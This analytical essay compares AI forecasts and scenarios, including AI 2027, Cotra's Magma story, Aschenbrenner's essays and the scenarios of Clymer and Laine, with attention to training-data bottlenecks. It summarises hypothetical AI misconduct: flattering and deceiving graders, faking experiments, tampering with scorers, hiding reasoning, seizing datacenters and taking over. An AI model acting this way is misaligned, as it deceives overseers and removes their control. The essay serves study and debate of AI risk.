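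This made him pessimistic about timelines. If developers must pay for so much made-to-order material, their models probably still lack the general ability to learn that AGI would need. Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and he doubted that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

In a forum discussion of the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one commenter summed up their response as "Yep. Still counts though." This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the progress was real, because a model that learned to repair software from expensive examples can still repair software. But the answer doesn't help a forecaster predict whether next year's examples will be available or what they will cost.

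Another commenter replied more fully that AI companies look for valuable skills their models lack, build data and environments for those skills, and include them in the next training run. This process might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. AI is also starting to automate the process, and models trained on enough different tasks may need less and less training for each new one. The commenter gave this view substantial weight without being sure of it, and wanted to know how much it would cost to build data and environments for every major job as companies do for math and coding, and how fast that cost would fall.

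In the worked example, the factor of 2 still holds if the cost of good training material falls quickly enough, regardless of who or what makes it.

The person who posted the essay had cited a paper by Gundlach and colleagues to support it. Others in the discussion pointed out that the paper traces a 6,930-fold gain to specific algorithmic changes, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold, which seems to leave only a factor of about 3 for data. One of the paper's coauthors then explained that they weren't claiming data made up the rest, and that their measure, how well models predict text, can miss improvements in what models can do. The poster corrected the post.

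Beren had proposed a more direct test that combines old and new model designs with old and new data while keeping computing power fixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. The researchers took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the 2025 data, a model needed a twelfth of the computing power to match one trained on the 2019 data. The 2025 recipe reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 3.7. When the researchers changed both, the reduction was about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate reductions would give 44-fold, so the multiplication in the worked example is a simplification.

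The result supports Beren's view that data is important, but only for the first stage of training and for tiny models. By Dean's estimate, OpenAI's largest training run of 2024 used about 30 million times as much computing power as the largest models in the experiment. The researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also note that their comparison doesn't capture how better designs made large-scale training possible.

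More importantly for *AI 2027*, none of the tested improvements came from paying experts or generating synthetic data. Most of the datasets were selections from the same huge collection of web pages, and they improved because people got better at collecting and filtering text. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the researchers cite, pointed out that automated researchers could speed up this work by trying a filter, training a small model and seeing whether the filter helped. The automated researchers would eventually run out of web pages to filter, though.

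Even if data produced most of the gain, it therefore matters what kind of data work was responsible. OpenBrain's AI researchers can probably continue a gain from filtering for a while, but if the gain came from recordings of month-long projects, they have to find a substitute for the recordings before they can speed it up.

### Models without a separate term for human data

The team's timelines and takeoff forecasts don't make this distinction. In the original takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. Lifland gave AXRP a rough example from memory. If people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the coder makes research five times faster, the step takes three-fifths of a year.

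The three years include any time the human researchers would have spent getting data they bought, but don't show it separately. If they would have spent two of those years waiting for contractors to finish long projects, dividing by five assumes that the contractors finish in under five months. The researchers might find a way to do without the projects, but the calculation doesn't include that possibility.

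The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more detailed. It includes computing power for training and experiments, human and AI coding labor, and research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. None of them is data. Lifland acknowledged that the model implicitly assumes "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". So if AI makes algorithms improve ten times faster, the model assumes that data improves ten times faster too.

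The central forecast for a superhuman coder is about five years later than in the version of the old model that the team considers most similar. The team attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from early research automation; about one each to revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments; and none to data.

Lifland moved his own median for an automated coder, a system that can replace a project's whole coding staff, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks it leaves out. He didn't say how much of the delay came from each, but he guessed that modeling data would lengthen timelines only "a bit", at least where companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. He also allowed that data might be less of a bottleneck than the model assumes.

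The assumption could matter more after coding is automated, when the model asks whether there will be a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress from AI improving its own software without more chips. Lifland explained the simplest version to AXRP using two numbers:

- *β* is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research a company needs for one tenfold increase in software efficiency.
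- *m* is how many tenfold increases in research effort it gets back from that improvement, because the better AI has better research taste.

If *m* is larger than *β*, each improvement speeds up research enough that the next arrives sooner, so progress accelerates. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of the research speed-up take 20% longer than the last, though doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

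The team sets *β* by running the model through the past decade or so and fitting it to what happened. Purchases of human data could distort this estimate. If accumulated research grew tenfold while software efficiency grew a thousandfold, *β* would be 1/3. But if purchases of human data were responsible for a factor of 10 in that efficiency growth, research achieved only a hundredfold gain, and *β* should be 1/2. With an *m* of 0.4, the model produces an explosion if *β* is 1/3 but not if it is 1/2.

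These numbers are also made up, and the error disappears if AI systems can replace the purchases as fast as they improve everything else. The error could reverse if they are better at making training material than at inventing algorithms. But a model that counts data as part of research can't represent the difference between these cases, however carefully the team estimates its other parameters.

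Kokotajlo thought poor data efficiency and an inability to keep learning on the job were two especially plausible limitations of current AI. But he thought AI systems might automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either, if companies trained them on vastly more varied RL environments, many with much longer tasks. Learning from all the copies at work could make up for needing so many examples, and building new environments quickly could make up for not learning on the job.

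This is close to what OpenBrain does in March 2027, and it is a coherent answer to Beren. But the model doesn't include estimates of how many environments that would take or how good AI would have to be at building them.

### AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. That is earlier than either forecaster's median in December 2025, when Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2030 and a superhuman AI researcher in 2031.

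When the group announced the scenario, it didn't explain how it had chosen 2030 or discuss training data, environments or human experts. If the date came from the AI Futures Model, it depends on data improving in step with algorithms. Lifland's adjustment for data would then be a reason to expect a somewhat later date even without a deal.

The recommended path depends much less on this, because a ten-year delay leaves time for 20 rounds of six-month recordings, one after another.

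## Two earlier accounts: Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

Two writers had told much of this story before *AI 2027*. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in which a company trains an AI scientist and loses control of it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling advanced AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could take over AI research by about 2027. Cotra thought the main danger was what human graders would teach the model, and she barely discussed whether a company could get enough human grading. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies might run out of data but would probably find a way around the shortage.

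### How Magma trains Alex

Cotra's fictional company, Magma, wants a model, which it calls Alex, that can do everything a scientist does at a desk, including searching the internet, using design software, writing code and training other models. Cotra imagined this happening in the late 2020s, sooner and more suddenly than she expected, though she gave AI this powerful more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years.

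Magma starts by training Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. It then trains Alex to imitate what a person would do at a computer. In a footnote, Cotra suggests that Magma could collect these demonstrations by capturing its employees' screens and logging their keystrokes. This stage only has to get Alex to act roughly as a person would, instead of pressing random keys.

Alex learns most of its skills through RL on tasks that Magma's engineers choose, a method Cotra calls "human feedback on diverse tasks." For software, Alex's score might depend on how fast the code runs, whether a compiler or a reviewer finds bugs, and what people think of the style. For business advice, it might depend on how promising an idea sounds and how well it works when someone tries it. Some scores are automatic, but people decide when to trust them, much as a manager decides how much weight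 to give a salesperson's sales figures.

Once Alex is good enough, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on chips, robots and software, and keeps training Alex on the results.

Cotra thought none of this required a new technique. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and "the money to hire a huge amount of human labor" to write and grade tasks could possibly have started in 2022. She didn't estimate how much labor it would take. She acknowledged in a footnote that the method might fail because developers can't produce tasks that are hard and varied enough, but the story assumes it works.

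Grading costs less than recording. If an expert paid $100 an hour can judge a finished six-month project in two hours, grading 64 attempts at it costs $12,800, compared with about $100,000 for a single recording. But a grader who spends two hours on six months of work will miss a lot, and in Cotra's story the danger comes from what graders miss.

### Why the graders' mistakes lead to a takeover

Alex would learn a lot about its graders, because it talks to people during training, reads about machine learning, and has to understand how companies train models in order to help train them. Cotra expects it to know its graders' biases at least as well as an English student knows a professor's politics.

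Suppose people grade 1,000 of Alex's answers and are wrong about the facts in 20 cases. A model that always tells the truth gets 980 points, while one that says what the graders believe gets all 1,000, so training favors the second. If Magma hires better graders who are wrong in only five cases, the gap shrinks, but the second model still scores higher. The two tie only if the graders never make a mistake. Honesty can therefore at best score as well as what Cotra calls "playing the training game", or doing whatever looks best to the graders.

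Random mistakes would matter much less. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits even when there are twenty random labels for every correct one, because the random labels don't favor any one wrong digit. But people often make the same mistakes as each other. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. Alex would get more reward for hiding what it had worked out about the solar system than for explaining it. Hiring a thousand more clerics as graders wouldn't help, because the extra human data would only teach Alex more precisely what its graders believe.

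While Alex works only on Magma's servers, the harm is mostly limited to flattery and convenient lies. After deployment, copies of Alex do research that makes it faster, cheaper and more numerous. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they score Alex on crude measures such as profits.

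Eventually the copies are powerful enough to get more reward by taking control of the scores than by earning them, for instance by seizing the datacenter where Magma stores the scores. Cotra thinks a model with some other goal would also do better without people in charge. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalizes it, training may teach Alex to wait until an attempt can't fail.

The claim that models exploit their graders' mistakes is much better supported than the claim that they would go on to seize power. Researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking, while Cotra bases the takeover claim on reasoning about what training rewards. Some people had told her that training might favor honesty, perhaps because honesty is simpler than sustained deception. She replied that it would be strange if training could produce a brilliant scientist but could not find a strategy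 that reliably scores higher than honesty.

That is a good reason to expect flattery and convenient lies, but it doesn't settle whether a model that learned to please its graders would use force to keep its scores high once it could. Cotra wasn't confident of her conclusion, and she applied it only to a company that races ahead with basic precautions.

AI companies trained models in the order Cotra described, first on prediction, then imitation, then RL. For coding, they rely more on automatic graders than her emphasis on human feedback suggests. She expected a mix of human and automatic grading, but focused on human graders because many researchers already agreed that fully automatic ones were risky. Her argument also applies to tests, because a model can exploit a weak test without understanding anyone's psychology.

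Meta has tried to collect demonstrations the way Magma does. In April 2026 it announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, which it said needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it, and by early June Meta was letting staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month Meta paused the program because it had exposed sensitive data to the whole company, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) listed it as suspended in September. Cotra's footnote treats such recordings as a by-product of ordinary work, but Meta had trouble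 collecting them even from its own employees.

### Why Aschenbrenner expected companies to get past the data wall

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated two trends. Each year, developers were using about three times as much computing power to train their best models, and better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as effective. Together they multiplied effective compute by about ten every year. He also expected developers to remove obvious limitations, such as models' inability to use a computer properly or to work on a task for more than a few minutes.

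He warned that a shortage of text could break the trend. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, has about 30 trillion tokens after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but they gain almost nothing after about 16 passes.

Sixteen passes through 30 trillion tokens make 480 trillion, 32 times what Llama 3 used. Under a common rule that Aschenbrenner uses elsewhere in the essay, a model trained with 100 times the computing power needs ten times the data, so 480 trillion tokens would be enough for about 1,000 times Llama 3's computing power. He thought the largest training clusters would very likely grow 100-fold by the end of 2027 and could plausibly grow almost 1,000-fold. There might therefore be just enough web text until then, but this rough estimate is generous, because a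 model learns less from repeated text than from new text well before the sixteenth pass.

Aschenbrenner's main reason for optimism was a comparison with how a student learns from a difficult math textbook. The student reads a few pages, thinks about them, talks to friends, tries the exercises, gets some wrong and tries again. A language model in training skims the book at great speed, and a student who did the same wouldn't learn much either. Models might therefore get far more out of the same text if developers found a way to let them study it. Aschenbrenner saw synthetic data, self-play and RL as attempts to do this.

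Aschenbrenner's best evidence is that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its prompt. It did about as well as a person could from the same materials. Models can therefore already learn from very little material, but they don't keep what they learn this way. He hoped that practice could make this learning permanent.

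This makes better sample efficiency look achievable, but the student can also often find out which answers are wrong by checking the solutions at the back of the math textbook. There is no answer key for a month of original research.

His second comparison, with AlphaGo, has the same problem. AlphaGo first imitated the games of human experts, then played millions of games against itself and became better than any human player. Aschenbrenner called finding an equivalent of this self-play step a key research problem for getting past the data wall. Self-play gave AlphaGo an endless supply of new positions, and the rules of Go determined who won each game, but Aschenbrenner didn't say what would replace those rules as a grader.

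Aschenbrenner also argued that companies would have a strong incentive to improve sample efficiency. Nobody had tried very hard, he wrote, because training on more text kept working. Once it stopped working, every leading company would put billions of dollars and its best people on the problem. He added that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that data wouldn't block progress, and that skeptics had wrongly predicted limits to deep learning many times before. The incentive is real, but it also encourages companies to buy more data from people, which delays the data shortage without ending it.

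Aschenbrenner thought a solution might even push progress above the trend, since models spend most of their training on low-quality web pages. But he also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

### Records of month-long work

The data wall in this argument is a shortage of text for the first stage of training, while OpenBrain is short of records of long projects. Aschenbrenner noticed that second shortage too. He estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 170-hour month of work comes to about a million tokens. Models in 2024 could use only hundreds before becoming incoherent. In a footnote, he explained that the internet has very few complete records of someone's reasoning over a month-long project, so models had little chance to learn how to plan such work or correct mistakes in it.

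In *AI 2027*, people make the missing records. Aschenbrenner thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough, because models already had most of the ability they needed and lacked only a few skills, such as checking their work.

Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. RL has become a central part of training, and models can now do much longer tasks. But this progress took more than a small amount of RL, and people still make many of the training tasks, whereas AlphaGo needed no new human games for its second step.

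### The obstacles on Aschenbrenner's list

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He discusses five things that might prevent this:

- Experiments need computing power, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He considers this the most important obstacle, but expects them to use the computing power at least ten times as well by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments.
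- The last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which would leave people holding up the rest. He expects this to cost a couple of years.
- Algorithms can only become so efficient. He thinks there is room for at least another 100,000-fold gain.
- Ideas get harder to find, so a huge workforce might only keep progress at its current speed. He answers that a millionfold increase in research effort is far more than that would take.
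- For the same reason, a burst of progress might soon fade. He thinks research has paid off well enough in the past to keep it going, and that even a burst that faded could be enormous.

Data isn't on the list, and the essay mentions a shortage of it only in robotics, where no collection of robot actions is as large as the internet. The essay presents it as good news that people learn from far less data than models do, because this suggests that algorithms can still improve a lot.

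There are two reasonable defenses of leaving data off Aschenbrenner's list. First, the explosion starts only once models can do an AI researcher's whole job, so companies must have got past the data wall by then. Second, AI researchers can produce data by running experiments. Aschenbrenner suggests training models to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments, which would give them better intuitions than any person has. He estimates that a leading company's training cluster could soon run tens of millions of GPT-3-sized experiments a year, so a million would take up at most a tenth of its time. A shortage of data would then be a shortage of computing power, which is the first item on his list.

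This proposal for teaching research taste is more concrete than the one in *AI 2027*. It would probably help a model avoid wasted experiments, but it would do less to teach the model which questions are worth asking. Results from small models also don't always hold for large ones.

Data also affects Aschenbrenner's answer to the last obstacle. He reasons that algorithms became about 100 times as efficient over four years while research effort at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. Progress can keep accelerating if each tenfold improvement makes further progress less than ten times harder, and these figures easily meet that condition. But he counts better data as an algorithmic improvement, so data bought from people could inflate his estimate of what research achieves, as it could in the AI Futures Model. The effect is probably small for the years before 2024, when most training text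 came from the web, but anyone repeating the calculation today would have to account for companies' spending on human data since then.

### What people still supply

Cotra and Aschenbrenner disagree about who produces the training material. In Cotra's scenario, employees of the AI company Magma supply demonstrations, and people it hires write and grade tasks. Magma's model, Alex, never fully takes over this work. After deployment, Alex's own research provides new training tasks, but people still control the rewards until Alex seizes control of them. In *Situational Awareness*, the internet supplies the initial text, and models have to produce most of the training material after that. Aschenbrenner gives no date for this change, but his forecast requires it to happen before 2027.

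Aschenbrenner gives people a role as graders. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he notes that pay for this work had risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour within a few years, and he expected that even the best experts would soon not be good enough. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented, a human grader can't tell whether the code contains a backdoor. So human feedback might stop being useful while the models still need someone to check them. Cotra's Magma faces the same problem once its staff can judge Alex only by profits.

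Aschenbrenner also shares Cotra's concern about what RL rewards. If a company trains a model by trial and error to make as much money as possible over a year, the model may learn to lie and commit fraud, because both can be profitable. He therefore recommends that companies delay RL on the final results of long tasks for as long as they can. He considers imitation relatively safe.

This advice conflicts with his first essay, which relies on RL and self-play to get past the data wall and to teach models long tasks. A company that followed the advice would need demonstrations of month-long projects, and he had pointed out that hardly any exist. It would have to pay people to record them, as OpenBrain does in January 2027.

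## Two stories of February 2025: Joshua Clymer's takeover and Rudolf Laine's history to 2040

Two scenarios from February 2025, about two months before *AI 2027*, do not include paid recordings of long projects. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* is by Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In it, a model takes over most of a company's AI research within a year and defeats humanity in the next. In Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, people still choose research agendas around 2030. Both stories start with models practicing on code and math, but they differ on how models learn work that can't simply be marked right or wrong.

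Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, combines a reading of the story with an interview with him. In the interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and the chance that AI that broadly competes with people would arrive within a year at about 30%. Both would have to happen for the story to come true, and if they were independent, the chance of that would be 12%. Most of the story's dates have now passed without a takeover, as he expected.

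### A model that makes its own problems

In February 2025, a company called OpenMind has just released U2, a model that can use a computer. It trains the next model, U3, in a loop:

1. OpenMind generates thousands of programming and math problems.
2. The model thinks about each problem until it reaches an answer.
3. Training reinforces "the traces of thinking that lead to A grades."
4. U2 turns code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, into harder and more realistic tasks, and the loop repeats.

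In Clymer's story, "models are learning to train themselves." OpenMind hires nobody to write problems or record work. People contribute only what they have already put on the internet. This looks like a perpetual motion machine to some of the engineers, who can hardly believe that it is enough.

For code, running a program gives the model information it didn't already have. If the program crashes, the model's idea was wrong, however convincing its reasoning looked. But the story doesn't explain who or what awards the A grades. A project's own tests can grade a task made from GitHub code, as they do for the username bug. A newly invented math problem needs a correct answer to grade against, and the model that invented the problem may have got the answer wrong.

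OpenMind's RL runs cost between $1 million and $10 million in 2024 and reach $100 million by the middle of 2025. Mechanize estimated that each task uses $2,400 of computing power. At that rate, a $100 million run would use about 42,000 tasks, which would cost between $8 million and $83 million to buy at $200 to $2,000 each. OpenMind could probably raise that money, but outside firms would need time to build and check so many tasks, so U2's more important contribution is speed. The story therefore depends on U2's tasks being about as useful as the ones a company could buy.

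In the interview, Clymer gave two reasons why progress might be this fast. The first was that companies were about to spend 10 or even 100 times as much on RL runs. The second was that in one year, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about two minutes of human work to about two hours. That is a 60-fold increase, and another such increase would bring it to 120 hours, or three working weeks. He acknowledged that a single year of data was a weak basis for extrapolation. Like Kokotajlo's early intuition, his argument is about the amount of training, and it assumes there will be enough good tasks to spend the money on.

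### Learning research taste from the past

By October 2025, U3 writes almost all of OpenMind's code. People still choose the experiments, because U3 has worse research taste than they do and the company has no computing power to waste.

OpenMind's solution is to train U3 to forecast. Researchers hold back recent information, have the model think for hours about what will happen in 2025, and use the results to train it. They then teach it to reach the same conclusions immediately, much as OpenBrain does with distillation. Next they have it predict the results of every machine learning paper and experiment on record.

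This is the best idea about training data in the story. The answers already exist, so nobody has to pay an expert to grade the predictions. It also avoids the long wait for recordings, since a grader can immediately score a prediction about a finished six-month project.

Good predictions would also let OpenMind get more successful experiments from the same computing power. Suppose it has 100 possible experiments, of which 10 would work, and enough chips to run 10. If it picks at random, it should expect one success. If U3 can pick experiments that work half the time, OpenMind should expect five.

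The published record is a poor guide to which experiments work, though, because researchers mostly publish their successes. If 80% of published ideas worked but only 10% of the ideas people tried did, a model trained on papers would be much too optimistic. OpenMind's own records would be more useful because they include failures, but they cover only ideas its staff thought worth trying. U3 might also learn to predict results well without learning which questions are worth asking. The same problem might affect Aschenbrenner's similar plan to train models on the outcomes of experiments.

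In Clymer's story, forecasting is nevertheless enough to improve U3's taste in experiments, and by December U3 chooses most of them itself. This change takes about two months, and the rest of the story depends on it. If U3's taste had stayed mediocre, OpenMind's researchers would still be choosing its experiments, and U3 couldn't have improved itself so quickly or with so little of its work visible to them.

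### How OpenMind's staff lose track

OpenMind's employees skim 1% of U3's experiments, or perhaps fewer. If U3 faked 20 experiments, a random 1% sample would include at least one of them only 18% of the time, and somebody would still have to recognize it as a fake. U3 might well fake experiments, since earlier in training it made impressive plots from invented results and tampered with the machines that computed its score. The researchers seem to fix this after several months, but some suspect that they have only hidden the problem.

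They can't find out by reading U3's reasoning, because it now consists of lists of numbers instead of words. U3 works at 10 times the speed of a top researcher, then 20 times, and a few weeks later 100 times.

U3 also takes over the production of its training data. Small copies search for mistakes in its reasoning, and large, fast copies write long worked examples that correct them. OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for demonstrations of long tasks like these, but no person has ever done the tasks in U3's examples. Clymer doesn't explain how the small copies recognize a mistake or how anyone knows that the corrections are right. If all the copies have the same blind spot, this method could make it worse. U3's jump from 20 to 100 times human speed and its secret seizure of OpenMind's data centers in March 2026 both depend on this not happening.

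Lukas Petersson, who conducted the interview, pointed out that companies were using RL mainly for math and code, where they could verify the answers. He asked what reward could lead a model to conclude that humans govern themselves badly. Clymer replied that no reward was needed, because a model that thinks for long enough may change its goals by accident and keep the new ones. If the chance of this were 0.1% in each hour of thinking, the chance of it happening within 1,000 hours would be about 63%. This is a fair answer about goals, which can change without a grader, but research skill is unlikely to improve by accident.

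Data does become scarce in the story when U3 turns to biology to develop a weapon. Clymer told Petersson that existing biological datasets were too small, so he had U3 create its own training data with simulations. U3 also sets up laboratories where hired workers wear cameras and follow its instructions. Its biggest delay is waiting days for experiments to finish, and the project takes about four months.

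### Laine's rule: what a grader can check comes first

Laine's scenario is also deliberately specific, but he wrote it to describe what might happen if current trends continue. RL brings quick gains in 2024 and 2025, because companies had spent years scaling up text prediction and had barely started on RL. Further progress is harder. A model has to take the steps of a long task one after another, so the company can't finish sooner just by using more chips. Developers also have to decide what to reward, and when a model fails to learn, they often can't tell whether the task is too hard or their code has a bug.

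Code and math are the exceptions, because their answers are easy to check. In the story, AI writes almost all new code by late 2026. Companies run tests on the code and have a second model grade its style and how easy it will be to extend. Math has no problem with data quality because, as Laine puts it, "you can just check the proof." His fictional Google DeepMind solves one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, almost entirely with AI, in 2025 or 2026.

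The same rule explains which tasks models do best around 2030. They are far beyond people in math and code. In sales calls, where they can try many approaches quickly but there is less room to improve, they are better than every human, though not enormously so. On long tasks where success is hard to define, they are only "roughly human-level."

Laine's account of how RL spreads from one field to another is more careful than Clymer's, because in it a model's skill depends on how well its work can be graded. Laine also leaves a lot for human experts to do.

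### The experts who keep teaching

In the story, Anthropic's employees start using its largest model as a team of interns in mid-2025 and spend six months giving it detailed feedback. The company expands this feedback with synthetic variations, filters it with methods such as debate, in which models argue against each other to expose errors, and trains on what remains. By mid-2026 the model makes the staff 60% more productive, up from 25% in 2025.

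Laine doesn't say how much feedback this takes. If 500 people each gave an hour a day for 125 working days, Anthropic would have 62,500 hours of it, compared with the 40 million hours a year that OpenBrain buys. Most of the training data would therefore have to come from the synthetic variations. But this feedback comes from AI researchers and is about AI research, so an hour of it may be far more useful than an hour from a contractor.

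In Laine's story, OpenAI has no comparable system, partly because there is less trust inside the company. This detail was perceptive, given how Meta's employees later reacted when the company began logging their keystrokes. The story's Anthropic also sells a tool that observes someone's digital work and builds an automated version of it. This is the closest thing in the story to recorded demonstrations, but the tool writes instructions and software around a model and doesn't retrain it.

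Experts matter even more in fields without clear answers. In 2028, Google DeepMind finds a mathematical framework that unites general relativity and quantum mechanics. Physicists and AI agents first build a huge dataset of papers, observations and criticisms of the papers, and leading physicists comment on the AI's theories as it develops them. Several readers thought this was too optimistic. One argued that physicists already have plenty of frameworks but lack the experimental data to choose between them, because the necessary energies are far beyond any foreseeable technology. Laine had allowed for part of this objection, since in his story only expensive experiments can show which version of the theory is correct.

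Fiction works similarly. Small groups of devoted readers collect works they admire, critique what the models write, and use both to train better models. The models catch up with great human authors only in the genres where somebody does this.

In Laine's story, data is scarcest in robotics. Robots learn from their own work in factories and homes, and simulations help but aren't good enough to replace that experience. "Ultimately, it just takes data," Laine writes. By the late 2020s, few good businesses are left for people to start, and he advises human founders to find a physical job that robots can't do yet, hire people to do it for AI customers, and use their work to build a training dataset. These employees are in effect data contractors.

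### When people stop being needed

In Laine's history, Anthropic has models by 2028 that are superhuman at coding, math and much of AI research. Progress still doesn't explode, because experiments need a lot of computing power and the models' research taste isn't far above human level. The company expects to improve that taste with more RL on long tasks and by having copies of the model learn from each other's successes. Laine calls this "expensive, vague, and uncertain work."

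Most competent companies stop hiring purely technical staff around 2028. One reader asked whether this meant models already matched the best humans in research taste. It doesn't have to, since a company could keep its few people with excellent taste and hire nobody else. By 2030, OpenAI has dismissed almost all its employees. They had been useful partly because they knew things about the company that nobody had written down, but its largest model can now work these out.

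In the wider economy, human labor loses its value more slowly. Office workers in rich countries mostly supervise AI by the late 2020s, and around 2030 their employers stop hiring, even to replace people who retire. But they don't fire many people, partly because they can't tell which ones the organization still depends on. Robots can in principle do most manual jobs by 2034. By 2040, AI systems make nearly every important decision.

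Laine doesn't explain how AI learns to do office work. In his story, OpenAI's best model in late 2026 is still unreliable at using a computer and bad at long tasks, but its successor in 2027 can do a lot of office work without supervision. The end of office hiring in the story depends on this improvement. Laine doesn't mention contractors recording office tasks or a company building simulated workplaces.

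The opposite objection applies after 2030. A reader asked why companies still wouldn't have found a way, even an inefficient one, to teach models to handle long, ambiguous tasks, when humans learn to do it. In the story, OpenAI is worth about $10 trillion in 2028. OpenBrain's $4 billion a year for recordings would be 0.04% of that, and OpenAI would have had several years to collect them. Laine's slower pace makes sense only if such recordings teach models surprisingly little about judgment or companies have some reason not to buy them, and he doesn't argue for either.

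### Why one story is faster

| Event | Clymer's story | Laine's story |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes almost all new code | October 2025, at OpenMind | Late 2026 |
| Models do most AI research themselves | December 2025 | About 2028 |
| AI no longer needs human manual labor | 2031 | About 2034 |

AI progress doesn't wait for contractors to record long projects in either story, so that can't explain why Clymer's is faster. Clymer's U3 skips the slow acquisition of research taste. It learns in about two months from the results of past experiments, while Laine's models are still learning from long, expensive RL runs years later. Clymer's story therefore assumes away a training step that Laine's keeps, but that step is slow because there is no good grader.

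Computing power can't fully explain the difference either. It limits research in both stories, but U3 gets around the limit by choosing better experiments, while Laine's models choose less well and need more chips for each discovery. If training on past results worked as well for Laine's models as it does for U3, much of the delay in his story would disappear too. One reader with their own model of AI progress expected superintelligence less than a year after the point Laine's story reaches in 2027 or 2028, even with experiments limited by computing power.

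Robots are where Clymer most clearly leaves out a need for data. In his story, better software is nearly all they lack, and even cheap, imprecise joints can calibrate themselves with cameras and pressure sensors. Laine's robots need years of experience. But this doesn't make the takeover faster, because U3 uses human followers for physical work until 2031. (By then robots outnumber human laborers, which is easier when only 3% of humanity has survived.)

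Laine's story continues for years after 2028 mostly because adoption and manufacturing take time. Another reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine answered that it doesn't slow down, but people stop noticing it because little is still limited by a lack of intelligence. The remaining limits are factories, energy, land and permission. In Clymer's story, U3 acts without permission, whereas in Laine's 2027 many banks and healthcare companies are still doing the paperwork to buy AI tools that already work.

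## Scenarios in which data limits progress: the Centre for Future Generations and the UK government

In some scenarios written for policymakers, AI companies can't find enough training material to keep their models improving, which doesn't happen in any of the stories so far. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In one, "The Plateau", a shortage of data helps bring progress almost to a stop in 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five more for the British government, and progress slows after 2028 in two of them.

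Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities, so it would be unfair to treat The Plateau as a failed prediction, but its events should still follow from one another.

### How progress stalls in The Plateau

In the second half of 2025, AI companies start to run out of high-quality text on the internet. Their models are good at code and math, and accountants use specialized agents every day, but general-purpose agents plan badly and get sidetracked while browsing. Researchers fear that teaching agents real-world intuition will take even larger datasets. As rumors of a data wall spread, investors become reluctant to fund huge datacenters. A trade war between America and China also makes datacenters more expensive, and analysts expect an American recession.

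By mid-2026 in this scenario, the largest public models have still been trained with more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, because companies had funded the datacenters before the downturn. Most chips are now used for trial-and-error training with automated graders, which range from calculus checkers to scripts that check that an online order was placed. AI coding agents start building these graders. Models improve a lot at narrow tasks, but the skills don't carry over to other fields, so each field needs its own grader. Models also learn to trick the graders, and AI-built graders are often easier to trick.

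By late 2026, companies can't train larger models because they lack both data and money. They try to get more out of the data they have, but none succeed. Businesses adopt AI slowly, since most serious uses require customisation, security reviews and staff training. The economic transformation investors hoped for doesn't arrive, which makes them even less willing to invest.

In early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt, using five times the computing power of any public model and a new method that combines text prediction with RL. The story then has two endings. In one, the new model is only slightly more reliable, and AI stocks crash. In the other, it works reliably for much longer, and a competitor matches it four months later.

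The second ending weakens the case for a data wall, because the wall in The Plateau lasts only until somebody has the right research idea. Under the rule of thumb that Aschenbrenner used, five times the computing power needs about 2.2 times the data. FrontierAI presumably doesn't have that much, so its new method must learn more from the same data, which nobody could do a few months earlier.

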